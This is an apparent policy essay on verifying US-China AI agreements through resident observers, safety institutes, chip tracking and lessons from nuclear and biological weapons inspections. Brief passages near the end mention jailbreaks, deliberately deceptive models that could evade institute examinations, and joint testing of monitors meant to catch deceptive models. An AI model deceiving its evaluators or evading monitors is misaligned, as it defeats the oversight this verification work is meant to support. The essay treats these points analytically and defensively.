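An institute mostly tests models built by others. By the time a model arrives, the company has usually chosen the training methods and done most of the training. An observer at the institute would learn which tests the government runs, how well its testers can draw out a model's skills, and which scores cause concern. They would learn little about the company's other projects, and nothing about a military laboratory that never sends the institute a model.

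The type of access also matters. Scholefield and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where evaluators use a model as an ordinary customer would, from white-box access, which can include the weights and permission to fine-tune them. With black-box access, an institute could do only the part of the hacking experiment that came before the fine-tuning.

With a downloadable model, the institute could run the whole experiment itself. The British institute has tested the hacking skills of two downloadable Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them about as capable as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A resident observer could watch this kind of government research on dangerous capabilities much as they would in any other laboratory. This would be worth doing because a state that wanted to cheat might well use its own testers.

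However, institutes are wary of sharing this part of their work even with allies. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) lists techniques for drawing out capabilities among the things institutes might withhold from each other, and suggests that only governments that already exchange intelligence should share methods for national security tests. Canada's institute has since argued for being open about a test's purpose and method, but withholding chemical, biological and cyber test data and the details of successful jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Under these rules, an observer could read the plan for the hacking experiment but not see the 100 practice targets or the examples used in training.

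The companies might object more strongly. Adan and colleagues expect them to be less willing to let an institute test their models if it passes the results on. The White House was unwilling to let Britain, a close ally, see new American models first. If the British institute let a Chinese official watch its tests, it would probably lose access to those models, and the official could then watch only tests of models that anyone can download.

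### How closely the institutes already work together

The institutes have had an international network since November 2024. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain coordinates the network, and the other nine members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's latest meeting, in Seoul, which coincided with the network's first guidance on good practice for outside evaluators. The network has no authority over companies or its members.

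The closest cooperation so far between members was in late 2024, when the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

The network has also run three joint exercises, the first in November 2024. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the third, which tested AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks).

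| | Second exercise, February 2025 | Third exercise, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both downloadable | Two unnamed models, one of them downloadable |
| Tasks | About 700 prompts on crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks | 158 tasks on fraud and leaks of private data, plus separate hacking tests |
| Languages | Ten | Nine, for fraud and leaks |
| Leader | Singapore | Singapore for fraud and leaks, Britain for hacking |

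In the second exercise, the models' safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English. The gap was at most about 10 to 15%, but it appeared even in widely used languages such as Mandarin and Japanese. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest. In several languages, including Mandarin and Malay, the models sometimes warned the user about a harmful request and then partly answered it. Another AI model also graded the answers, which worked as a first pass but missed subtler harms that human graders caught.

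Both exercises were meant more to improve testing methods than to score models. The language result suggests that evaluators from rival states, such as the United States and China, could test the same model in good faith and reach different conclusions because each side wrote its prompts in its own language.

The members contributed very unequally. In the second exercise, Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages and sent the answers out for grading. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classifies Kenya's part as "extractive collaboration". Kenyan staff graded the answers in Kiswahili and wrote that part of the analysis, but they did not choose the models or the measures, and no record shows that they had a right to repeat the test. Kenya had a larger role in the third exercise, writing ten of the fraud tasks. The United States is the only member missing from both exercises' lists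 of participants.

A rival would insist on the rights that Kenya lacked. Australia and Japan came closer to having them in the second exercise, because they reran the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own systems. Two governments that distrusted each other could also rerun tests on any downloadable model and compare scores without exchanging observers. For a closed model, one side would have to give the other access or ask it to accept the result.

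### Staff exchanges

None of these exercises required an official to work inside another country's institute, though some governments have discussed it. When the British and American institutes agreed to cooperate in April 2024, they said they would explore exchanges of personnel. Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), an announcement from October, renews an agreement from May 2024, and the two governments are still "exploring staff exchanges". The announcement includes no terms for exchanges and names nobody who has moved. Sensitive reports would go through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance both countries belong to.

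Two allies with a long history of sharing secrets are still exploring the idea after more than two years, so rivals should not expect to manage it quickly. The institutes are small and can't easily spare people, which may explain the delay.

Exchange staff normally work for the host and keep its secrets, while an observer has to report home. A treaty could combine the two roles by letting a visiting evaluator take part in the tests but report only whether the institute had carried them out properly. The evaluator would probably see more than an observer who only watched.

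### China's association of institutes

China's counterpart to these institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which began in February 2025 alongside an AI summit in Paris. It is a coalition of existing organizations, and its listed address is at Tsinghua University in Beijing. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) finds that CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. Its leaders say, credibly, that the government supports it, but its exact relationship with the government is unclear.

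The association does not test models itself, but three of its members do: the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Some of their tests resemble British and American ones, such as checking whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. In other tests, they look for answers that would damage China's image. Singer and colleagues add that the quality of the tests is sometimes hard to judge.

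An American observer would therefore see little at the association's office, and China would have to send them to one of the members instead. That might be more informative than a posting in London, because the Shanghai laboratory and the Beijing academy both build models as well as test them, so the observer might see some development too. But neither is one of the country's leading AI companies, and the Beijing academy is on an American trade blacklist, which would complicate any formal exchange.

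China is not a member of the international network. As a compromise, Adan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that particular Chinese researchers or institutions could join as associates or observers and take part in selected working groups without a vote. This looks unlikely for now. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Asia Society adds that American officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers.

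### Giving the institutes treaty powers

The institutes would be much more useful places for an observer if they could demand access to models and stop projects. Scholefield and colleagues, two of whom work for the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, recommended a treaty granting these powers in March 2025. The institutes would set a limit on training computation and, above it, examine each model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings. A developer could continue only if its institute was convinced the risk was acceptable. Otherwise, the state would have to make sure development paused. The rules would ideally cover military models too. Unlike several other drafts, the proposal contains no exemption for an international research laboratory.

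It does not say who would check the institutes' own experiments. The treaty would also need a separate procedure for deliberately deceptive models, which could hardly pass such an examination.

Scholefield and colleagues expect that institutes would have to recognize one another's results, because some may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country. China would then have to rely on CAISI's results for American models, and the United States on a Chinese tester's results for Chinese models. A foreign observer could help a good deal by confirming that the institute had run the agreed tests and reported the scores it obtained, although the observer could not confirm that the company had submitted its strongest model. This is a much smaller task than finding a disguised project in a company's records, so an observer would be more likely to do it well.

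The main objection is that neither Washington nor Beijing has a suitable institute to empower. Asia Society argues that an effective agency would need technical skill, national security authority, a diplomatic mandate, a grasp of industrial policy and access to top leaders. In Washington, CAISI has the technical skill, the National Security Agency has far more influence, and the State Department has the arms control office. In Beijing, the internet regulator approves AI services for release, while the foreign ministry negotiates abroad but lacks the rank to direct the regulator, the planners or the army. An American tester and a Chinese diplomat could therefore agree on a procedure that neither had the power to carry out at home.

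This seems a strong objection to relying on the institutes as they are, but a weaker one to the treaty, because treaties often require governments to create the offices needed to carry them out. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires every member to have a national authority that deals with the inspectors. But that office mostly handles declarations and doesn't have to decide whether a new product is too dangerous to exist.

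Giving an institute more authority would also make it harder for the institute to admit foreign observers. If CAISI could halt a company's training run on security grounds, it would need secret intelligence, staff with security clearances and closed rooms. A treaty could avoid this by keeping the testers in a separate institute that admits observers, and by obliging the government to act on that institute's findings. Security agencies would still want to run the tests of models' hacking ability themselves, which a rival country would most want to watch.

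## Why can observers not show that there is no hidden program?

Every arrangement described so far puts foreigners in places the host has chosen to declare. They might learn a great deal about those places, but a state that wanted to break an AI agreement could do the banned work in another building, with people the observers had never met. Every report from the declared laboratory would still be accurate.

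Nuclear inspectors distinguish between a correct declaration and a complete one. A state's declaration is correct if inspectors can account for everything in it, and complete if the state has left nothing out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines its inspection system as a set of technical measures for checking both. Inspectors can test correctness by visiting the declared sites, but to test completeness they would have to know about the rest of the country, and nobody can search all of it.

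### Iraq before 1991

Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept inspection of all their nuclear material. But for two decades the International Atomic Energy Agency checked little beyond the material that states declared. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, trace this partly to the standard inspection agreement of the early 1970s. That agreement required the agency to cover all nuclear material, but limited inspectors on routine visits to agreed measuring points inside declared facilities. The system worked well for declared material, and they report no significant diversion of it.

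Iraq had signed this agreement. At Tuwaitha, a nuclear research center near Baghdad, it had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory, and inspectors visited them regularly. In other buildings on the same site, some next door, Iraqi scientists were separating plutonium, converting uranium and testing equipment to enrich it for bombs. Iraq was also building or running larger plants elsewhere, including plants at Tarmiya and Sharqat to enrich uranium with electromagnets. The agency discovered all this only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave it much wider powers in Iraq.

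Gaps in the rules had helped Iraq hide its program. The agreement exempted small quantities of material from inspection, and Iraq used some of this material for secret research at Tuwaitha. States did not have to report a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material entered it, so Iraq could legally build most of one in secret. Iraq declared its imported uranium concentrate and left it untouched, then supplied the secret program with more than 100 tons made from its own ore, which the agreement did not require it to report. A state under an AI agreement might similarly declare every chip it had imported and hide some that it had made.

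Other governments knew more than the inspectors did. At least one had suspected Tarmiya before the war, and several were intercepting parts bound for Iraq's centrifuge program, but they did not give the agency evidence it could act on. After the war they did, and their tips led inspectors to hidden equipment and a store of the program's documents.

A resident observer free to walk around Tuwaitha would probably have noticed something, but that would not have led the observer to Tarmiya unless somebody at Tuwaitha had talked.

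The agency's members later closed some of the gaps. According to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, between 1991 and 1993 they reaffirmed that inspections must cover completeness as well as correctness. In 1997 they approved the Model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement for states to adopt. It lets inspectors into every building on a nuclear site, and into other places when the agency has a question about them. It also requires states to report much more of their nuclear industry, including some work that involves no nuclear material.

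The agency's findings now depend on which agreements a state has accepted. In its statement for 2006, reprinted by the Acronym Institute, the agency concluded only that declared material had remained in peaceful use in the 78 states that had a full inspection agreement but no protocol in force. If a state also applies the protocol faithfully, the agency can extend that conclusion to all the state's nuclear material. Hiroshima for Peace counts 134 states without nuclear weapons that had ratified a protocol by November 2022. But even the broader conclusion means only that inspectors found no sign of undeclared work, not that they have proved there was none. Observers in an AI laboratory should use the narrower wording and report only that the declared work complied.

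What inspectors can establish also depends on whether the state cooperates. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in one campaign. Traces inspectors wiped from the equipment indicated several campaigns, and American satellite photographs showed two disguised structures that looked like waste stores. North Korea refused access to the structures, and the Security Council could not make it comply. South Africa, by contrast, let inspectors go wherever they thought necessary. They investigated a nuclear test shaft hidden under a concrete pad, and in 1993 the government disclosed that it had built and dismantled six bombs.

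AI inspectors would have no real equivalent of the wipe samples used in nuclear inspections. Uranium and plutonium leave particles on equipment for years, but a state that properly erases a disk may leave nothing to find.

### Russian laboratories that opened, and some that did not

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then built an enormous weapons program, much of it in institutes that looked civilian. In 1989 the director of one of them, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described the work. British and American experts visited four of the institutes in January 1991, including VECTOR, now the Russian smallpox repository. One VECTOR employee reportedly told a British visitor that the laboratory was working on smallpox. The visitors left suspicious, but Moscow kept denying that it had an offensive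 program until President Yeltsin acknowledged one in 1992.

That September the three governments made a deal, described in the US State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992). Russia said it had ended offensive research and halved the staff of its military biological programs. It agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site "at any time", with unrestricted access, sampling, interviews and recording. For military laboratories, the governments agreed only to set up a working group on visits.

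Only a few civilian visits took place. According to a minister's answer to the UK Parliament (1994), five Russian sites had been visited since the deal, while an answer in 1999 gave the total as four, the last in January 1994. Russian officials visited three American facilities and a British one in return. The working group met twice in 1994 and discussed rules for visits to military sites, but had not met again by 1999.

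Joint research lasted longer. The International Science and Technology Center opened in Moscow in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, with money from the United States and other governments. Western partners got to know the institutes and the people in them, and the Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (2002) reports that these relationships might do much to prevent the spread of weapons skills. The relationships also seem to have been the main benefit for verification, because a foreign partner on a long project can learn who works at an institute, what its equipment can do, and whether its research makes sense.

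None of this gave Americans access to the military laboratories. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, reviewed the aid program in *Biological Weapons* (2000). As quoted by the Acronym Institute, the report said Russia generally gave Americans access to the non-military institutes they were funding but "consistently rebuffed" attempts to inspect those run by the Defense Ministry. A year later, GAO reported that about 6,500 senior weapons scientists had worked on American-funded projects in 2000, out of an estimated 30,000 to 75,000. The State Department did not know where all the others were, and it had no access to those at critical military biological institutes.

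In April 2002 the United States decided not to certify that Russia was complying with the convention, as Rissanen recounts in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (2002). Russia's military laboratories may have been doing nothing illegal by then. But more than ten years of visits and joint projects at other sites had not established whether they were, because a state can open its former weapons institutes and still keep a program in places it never opens.

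An AI agreement could easily reproduce this problem. The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues would give foreign inspectors less physical access to data centers that matter to national security, and rely more on automated monitoring there. That makes the treaty easier to sign, but a rival would most expect cheating at military data centers.

### How much does a clean year prove?

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the other side has a hidden program. Observers then spend a year at the declared laboratories and report nothing unusual. If a hidden program existed, they might have noticed signs of it, such as good researchers repeatedly disappearing or a team knowing the result of an experiment it had never run. Assume they would notice a hidden program 10% of the time and would never raise a false alarm.

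If 20 of 100 countries in this position have a hidden program and the observers notice signs of it in two, then 18 of the 98 countries with a clean report, or about 18%, still have one. The year of observation has lowered the analyst's estimate by less than two percentage points.

A method that catches 70% of hidden programs would expose 14 of the 20. Six guilty countries would remain among 86 with a clean report, about 7%. In general, if *p* is the starting probability and *d* the chance of detecting a program that exists, the probability after a clean report is

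*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

| Chance of detecting a hidden program | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 47% |
| 40% | 13% | 38% |
| 70% | 7% | 23% |
| 95% | 1% | 5% |

A government that starts out more suspicious needs much better detection to become equally confident that there is no hidden program. To lower the estimated probability of a hidden program from 20% to 5% after finding nothing, the analyst would need a method that catches about 79% of hidden programs.

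Keeping observers in place for longer may not make up for a low detection rate. If each year gave an independent 10% chance of detecting a hidden program, five years without a detection would lower the estimated probability that one exists to about 13%. But the years are probably not independent, because a program that shares no staff, code or chips with the declared laboratories is as hard to detect in the fifth year as in the first. The estimate might then stay close to 18% for as long as the observers remained.

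Ten observers in one building would catch more mislabeled experiments there than five would, but they would be hardly more likely to learn about a data center in another province. A government that treats their reports as evidence about the whole country will be too confident that there is no hidden program.

### What a hidden AI program would need

Iraq needed large plants to enrich uranium, but AI research can start with much less. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimates that developers produced half of a set of important innovations with fewer than eight H100s. He catalogued 36 techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the computation used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which sixteen H100s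 could perform in about 42 minutes at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume.

Barnett's figures understate the compute used, because they leave out failed experiments, which the papers seldom report, and later work to confirm that an idea holds up at scale. On the other hand, the researchers had plenty of chips and little reason to use fewer, whereas a secret team would have such a reason. The median innovation is also taking more compute over time. If the trend continues, it will involve about 1,000 H100s by 2028, so the eight-chip figure may already somewhat understate what a hidden program would need.

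Even so, a small team could do useful banned research without breaking any rule about chips, because the 2025 draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s undeclared. Data center inspectors would have no reason to visit such a team.

Large training runs need more chips or more time. The table shows Scher and colleagues' rough judgment of how hard each cluster is to find, along with the time it would need, again at their assumed speed. The most powerful models of 2024 took about 10^25 FLOP.

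| H100s in the cluster | Difficulty of finding it | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Hard | 1 week | 2 years | 20 years |
| 100 | Perhaps quite hard | 28 hours | 4 months | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 3 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 12 days |

Sixteen chips would take two years to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, but a state that hid 100 chips could reach it in four months, and one that hid 1,000 could match the largest runs of 2024 in the same time. These estimates assume optimistic speeds, and a real cluster would lose time to breakdowns and poor connections. The hidden program would still be far behind a current frontier developer, which may use tens of thousands of chips or more.

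Better methods could narrow that gap. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling by two-thirds each year, four years of secret progress would let a run of 10^24 FLOP do what previously took 81 times as much computation. A small isolated team would almost certainly progress more slowly, since the historical rate comes from a whole field that shares its results.

Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem in verifying a research ban. He expects the problem to get worse because a hidden program will no longer need skilled people, only chips, once AI systems can do the research themselves.

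### What observers at declared sites still contribute

Observers can affect a hidden program only through the people it would need. A state that keeps its best researchers busy in declared laboratories can't easily use them elsewhere, and foreign colleagues would notice if they took long unexplained leave or stopped producing work. But a state could train younger people whom no foreigner has met, and the people who matter to a hidden program may be those who never join a joint project, as with the Russian weapons scientists.

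Observers also give potential whistleblowers someone to approach. Pasechnik exposed the Soviet program by defecting, and talking to a foreign colleague in the same building would be an easier first step. If each person in a hidden program had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be about 39% with 50 people and 5% with five. This is another reason that automated research, which needs fewer people, would be harder to catch.

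States can try to raise that 1%. The 2025 draft would forbid retaliation, cancel secrecy contracts that stop people from reporting violations, and offer asylum to informants and their families. Scher also suggests financial rewards like those of the US securities regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Scher and colleagues left rewards out of the draft, noting that a state might see them as payment for betraying one's country. A suspicious state might also stop its researchers from contacting anyone. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes regular interviews in person, so that every employee meets an inspector whether or not they have anything to report. The interview list would omit people who work only in the hidden program but include some of their friends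 and former colleagues.

A third benefit is that observers would know how fast the declared laboratories are improving their methods, which would provide a baseline for Scher's proposed test for unexplained gains in ability. The test could expose a hidden program that supplies methods to a public product, but not one whose models the state also keeps secret.

Access to the big declared clusters may be the most valuable thing observers can deny a cheating state. Suppose a state finds a better training method on hidden chips. If inspectors review the code of every large run on the declared clusters, including runs for exempt projects, the state has to leave the method unused, explain where it came from, or use it only on its hidden chips.

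### Chip tracking, intelligence and challenge inspections

People outside the laboratory must do the rest of the checking. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on detecting secret data centers. Only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips, so monitors can follow new chips to their destination. The 2025 draft would give each state 120 days to register its clusters, require updates at least every 90 days, and count a broken chip as working until inspectors had overseen its destruction.

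The weak point is the chips that companies sold before the agreement. If a country had a million of them and its register listed 99.9%, 1,000 would be missing, enough to complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in under two weeks.

Intelligence agencies would look for a hidden program. Wasil and colleagues write that satellites can spot cooling equipment and waste heat, and that electricity, customs and banking records can reveal large purchases or unexplained power use. They also list ways to evade each method. A state could put the data center underground, release its heat into a large body of water, buy through shell companies or use older chips. A hundred H100s draw perhaps 150 kilowatts, which would not stand out much in a city. These methods are therefore much more likely to reveal a training site than a research group.

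When intelligence does produce a lead, the draft allows challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site, up to 20 a year in each country. The host must grant access within 24 hours, and officials may search people and vehicles that leave in the meantime. These rules should stop anyone from moving a large cluster. There would still be plenty of time to erase the models, but the undeclared chips would themselves be evidence.

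The larger problem is that either country could block a search of its own territory, because the draft requires both the United States and China to agree to each inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. An AI agreement between rivals should probably copy this as far as it can, perhaps by guaranteeing each side a few inspections a year that the other cannot refuse. The two sides might still not use this right. Scher notes that no state has ever requested one of these challenge inspections under the chemical convention, perhaps because a request would amount to an accusation that might turn out to be wrong.

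No single check needs a 70% chance of detecting a hidden program, because several checks can reach that together. As an invented example, take a program with dozens of staff and a few hundred chips. Suppose that in a given year observers would have a 10% chance of detecting it, chip tracking 20%, intelligence 30% and whistleblowers 40%. If these chances were independent, the program would escape all four only 30% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6). For a program with five people and 16 chips, the chances might be 2%, 5%, 10% and 5%. Together the four checks would detect it in about one year in five, and a year without detection would lower an analyst's estimate that such a program exists from 20% to only about 17%.

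## What secrets and skills would the host give away?

An observer could learn a great deal about the declared laboratory, much of it irrelevant to the agreement, even while learning almost nothing about a hidden program. The host would have to weigh disclosing this information against whatever reassurance the visit gives the other side.

### What a visitor could learn

The hacking laboratory's most obvious secret is the weights of its improved model. They are easier to guard than anything a visitor can remember, because a visitor would have to leave with a file to take them.

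Training methods are easy to remember, since a useful one may fit on one page. A foreign colleague has to know them to do the job.

The test results are sensitive too. The other side can estimate from a score of 60 out of 100 how good the model would be as a weapon. The list of targets the model broke into may be even more useful to them. If the team modeled its practice targets on the host's own banks and power stations, an attacker can learn from that list where to start.

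Visitors also notice which software runs the cluster, which doors people prop open and who leaves a screen unlocked. If the military uses the same machines, the job records show how many chips it uses and when, even if nobody explains why.

Some of the most valuable knowledge is unwritten. An experienced researcher can tell when an odd-looking training run will correct itself and when to stop it, but may be unable to explain how. Scholars call this tacit knowledge, and people mostly acquire it by working beside someone who has it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in an article quoted in Asia Experts Forum's *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, argues that scientists need close technical cooperation to build enough trust to pass it on. A joint laboratory would provide that cooperation, so the foreign colleague, who has the best chance of recognizing a mislabeled project,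 would also take home the most skill.

How much each side gives away depends on who is ahead. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that when the two countries began to cooperate on nuclear science after their political opening in the early 1970s, the Americans led in every area and the Chinese were latecomers "eager to learn". The gap in AI seems much smaller, judging by the British institute's tests of Chinese models, so both sides would learn something from a joint laboratory, though probably not equally.

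### Why proof of compliance exposes weaknesses

States have faced this problem in most attempts to limit weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that it is the main reason such agreements are so uncommon. In the paper's model, one state might cheat and another monitors it. Monitoring has to catch cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the monitoring state would do better to break the agreement and exploit what it has learned.

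A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the two conditions can conflict. Suppose the host would gain 3 units by cheating undetected and lose 7 if caught. If the chance of detection is *d*, the host gains nothing on average from cheating when 7*d* is at least 3(1 − *d*), so *d* must be at least 30%. Suppose the agreement is worth 5 units to the visiting state, and access that gives a detection chance of *d* reveals secrets worth 10*d*. The visiting state will keep the agreement as long as 10*d* is no more than 5, so *d* can be at most 50%. Any access that gives a detection chance between 30% and 50% therefore meets both conditions. If the site held twice as many secrets, the maximum would fall to 25%, below the 30% minimum, and no level of access would work.

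Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections revealed only whether the host was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the host could keep granting more access until the other side was satisfied.

Iraq in the 1990s is their most striking case. It had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security service that guarded him. That service had also hidden the weapons programs, so inspectors had good reason to question its staff. But the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the 2003 war. A laboratory that keeps an observer out of a room might likewise be protecting something the agreement doesn't cover,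 and the observer's government would have trouble telling whether it was doing that or hiding a violation.

A host may also want to hide a weakness. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its forces partly because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material had fallen. An AI laboratory might be just as reluctant to show that its best model was worse than its rival assumed.

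The trade-off doesn't always prevent an agreement. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed that inspectors be able to visit any missile-related site at any time, then realized that it could not accept such visits itself. In 1986 it began to consider narrower inspections, which led to the monitoring at Votkinsk. A sensor there could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of a permitted one. Soviet leaders also changed their minds, after concluding that their military was objecting more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect real strength. The missiles hadn't become less secret, so the severity of the trade-off depends partly on political judgment.

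### The worst case, and whether exempt research belongs there

The loss to the host depends on what else is at the inspected site. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 weapon technologies, some in more than one period, on two properties. The first was how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second was how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines what else inspectors will see.

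| | Few uses | Uses throughout the military or economy |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognize | Long-range missiles since 1970: inspection is seldom an obstacle | Warships, aircraft, artillery: states rely on intelligence or tightly limited inspection |
| Military use is hard to recognize | Nuclear technology: states accept intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology: hardly any agreements |

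Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone". The one agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Satellites entered the zone in the 1970s, when a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American space shuttle. The Americans refused, but had no good way to prove the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections that could settle such questions might reveal too much about other American systems.

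Nuclear power is just as hard to distinguish from weapons work, but it is isolated from most other military activity. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal secrets from their nuclear industry, but they did not worry about the rest of their defenses. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that they weren't building a bomb.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, and exempt research looks like an extreme example. It can closely resemble banned work, and in a leading AI company it would be done alongside work on commercial products and perhaps military contracts. An observer who read enough records to check one experiment would also see much of the company's other work.

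But the host can change how isolated the research is. If the hacking team had its own building, its own eight chips and no other customers, its work would still be hard to judge, but there would be much less around it to spy on, as with nuclear technology. This is a strong argument for separate exempt laboratories, even if each state runs its own. The isolation would be incomplete, because a method for drawing out one model's skills would probably work on a military model too.

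### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, warns in *Proving the Negative* that better monitoring tools could expose more secrets. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare all training runs above a certain size. Software that is good at finding an undeclared run would also be good at extracting other information from the same records. The timing of jobs could show how often a laboratory tries new ideas, and chip failures could show how reliable the country's computers are. The other side could also store the records and analyze them again later with stronger AI systems.

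The host would fear this and hand over less data. The monitoring state would then be less certain of compliance and ask for more access, and opponents of the agreement in that state could cite the remaining uncertainty to demand even more. Suppose, in the earlier example, that a new AI tool made the same access 1.5 times as good at catching cheating but three times as revealing. Secrets would now be worth 20*d* instead of 10*d*. The ceiling on detection would fall from 50% to 25%, below the 30% needed to deter cheating, even though the tool had improved monitoring. A tool that improved detection more than espionage would raise the ceiling. Daley argues from arms-control history and has not measured these effects for any AI tool.

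Negotiations to ban all nuclear tests failed over the number of inspections allowed each year. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but each side's number reflected how much doubt it was willing to accept rather than a scientific requirement. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

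Daley's remedy is "filterability", his term for requiring that the evidence of compliance be separable from the secrets around it and that the host be able to check what the other side collected, kept and passed on. Designers would test how much a monitoring channel leaks when someone queries it repeatedly or combines its answers with other data. Daley concedes that nobody knows whether this can work against a determined state.

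Controlling what information leaves a site is especially hard with people. The host can read an observer's notes and keep them in the building, but it can't check what the observer remembers. Software filters can limit what leaves to a fixed set of facts. Coe and Vaynman consider an outside monitor who would see everything and report only whether the state had complied. This would in theory remove the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets, but both sides would have to trust that the monitor was impartial and that no intelligence service had compromised its staff, as the CIA did in Iraq.

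### Which safety research could rivals share?

Some kinds of safety research would give away more sensitive knowledge than others. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) sets out four risks. Cooperation might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up or pull ahead, expose secrets about other important technology, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. The paper applies these risks to four areas of work.

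| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help to the rival | Exposure of other secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI | Mostly unlikely | Often avoidable | Possible, about chips and site security | Hidden flaws that fake compliance |
| Shared protocols | Unlikely | Minimal | Little, if topics are chosen with care | Standards that favor one side |
| Shared computers and software | Possible | Possible, but easier to notice | Depends on what it builds on | Misuse and tampering |
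| Evaluation of models | Mainly indirect | Serious for ways of drawing out dangerous skills | Serious for subjects such as hacking | Depends on access to models |

Bucknall and colleagues consider verification methods and protocols the easiest areas to share. A tool that confirms how much computation a training run used doesn't improve anyone's model, and both sides are more likely to trust a tool they built together. Protocols mostly consist of common knowledge. The Open Skies Treaty, which let states fly over one another's territory, similarly kept its flights acceptable by allowing only certified sensors with an agreed resolution. To guard against hidden flaws in a verification tool, Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders to find faults.

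Dangerous-capability research raises nearly all the worst concerns in the evaluation row. A rival could use the hacking team's recipe to build a weapon, and the practice targets may reflect real weaknesses in the host's networks. Even the scoring method would help a rival, who needs a way to measure progress toward a better attacker. Tests for bias or false statements carry far less risk, but they would seldom need an exemption.

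The table has no separate row for misalignment research. Some of this research looks fairly safe to share, because Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could jointly test the systems that monitor and control models without the risks of testing the models' abilities. For example, a shared laboratory could check whether a monitor catches a small, deliberately deceptive model. Research into new training methods would be harder to share, since a better method may help the rival as much as it helps safety.

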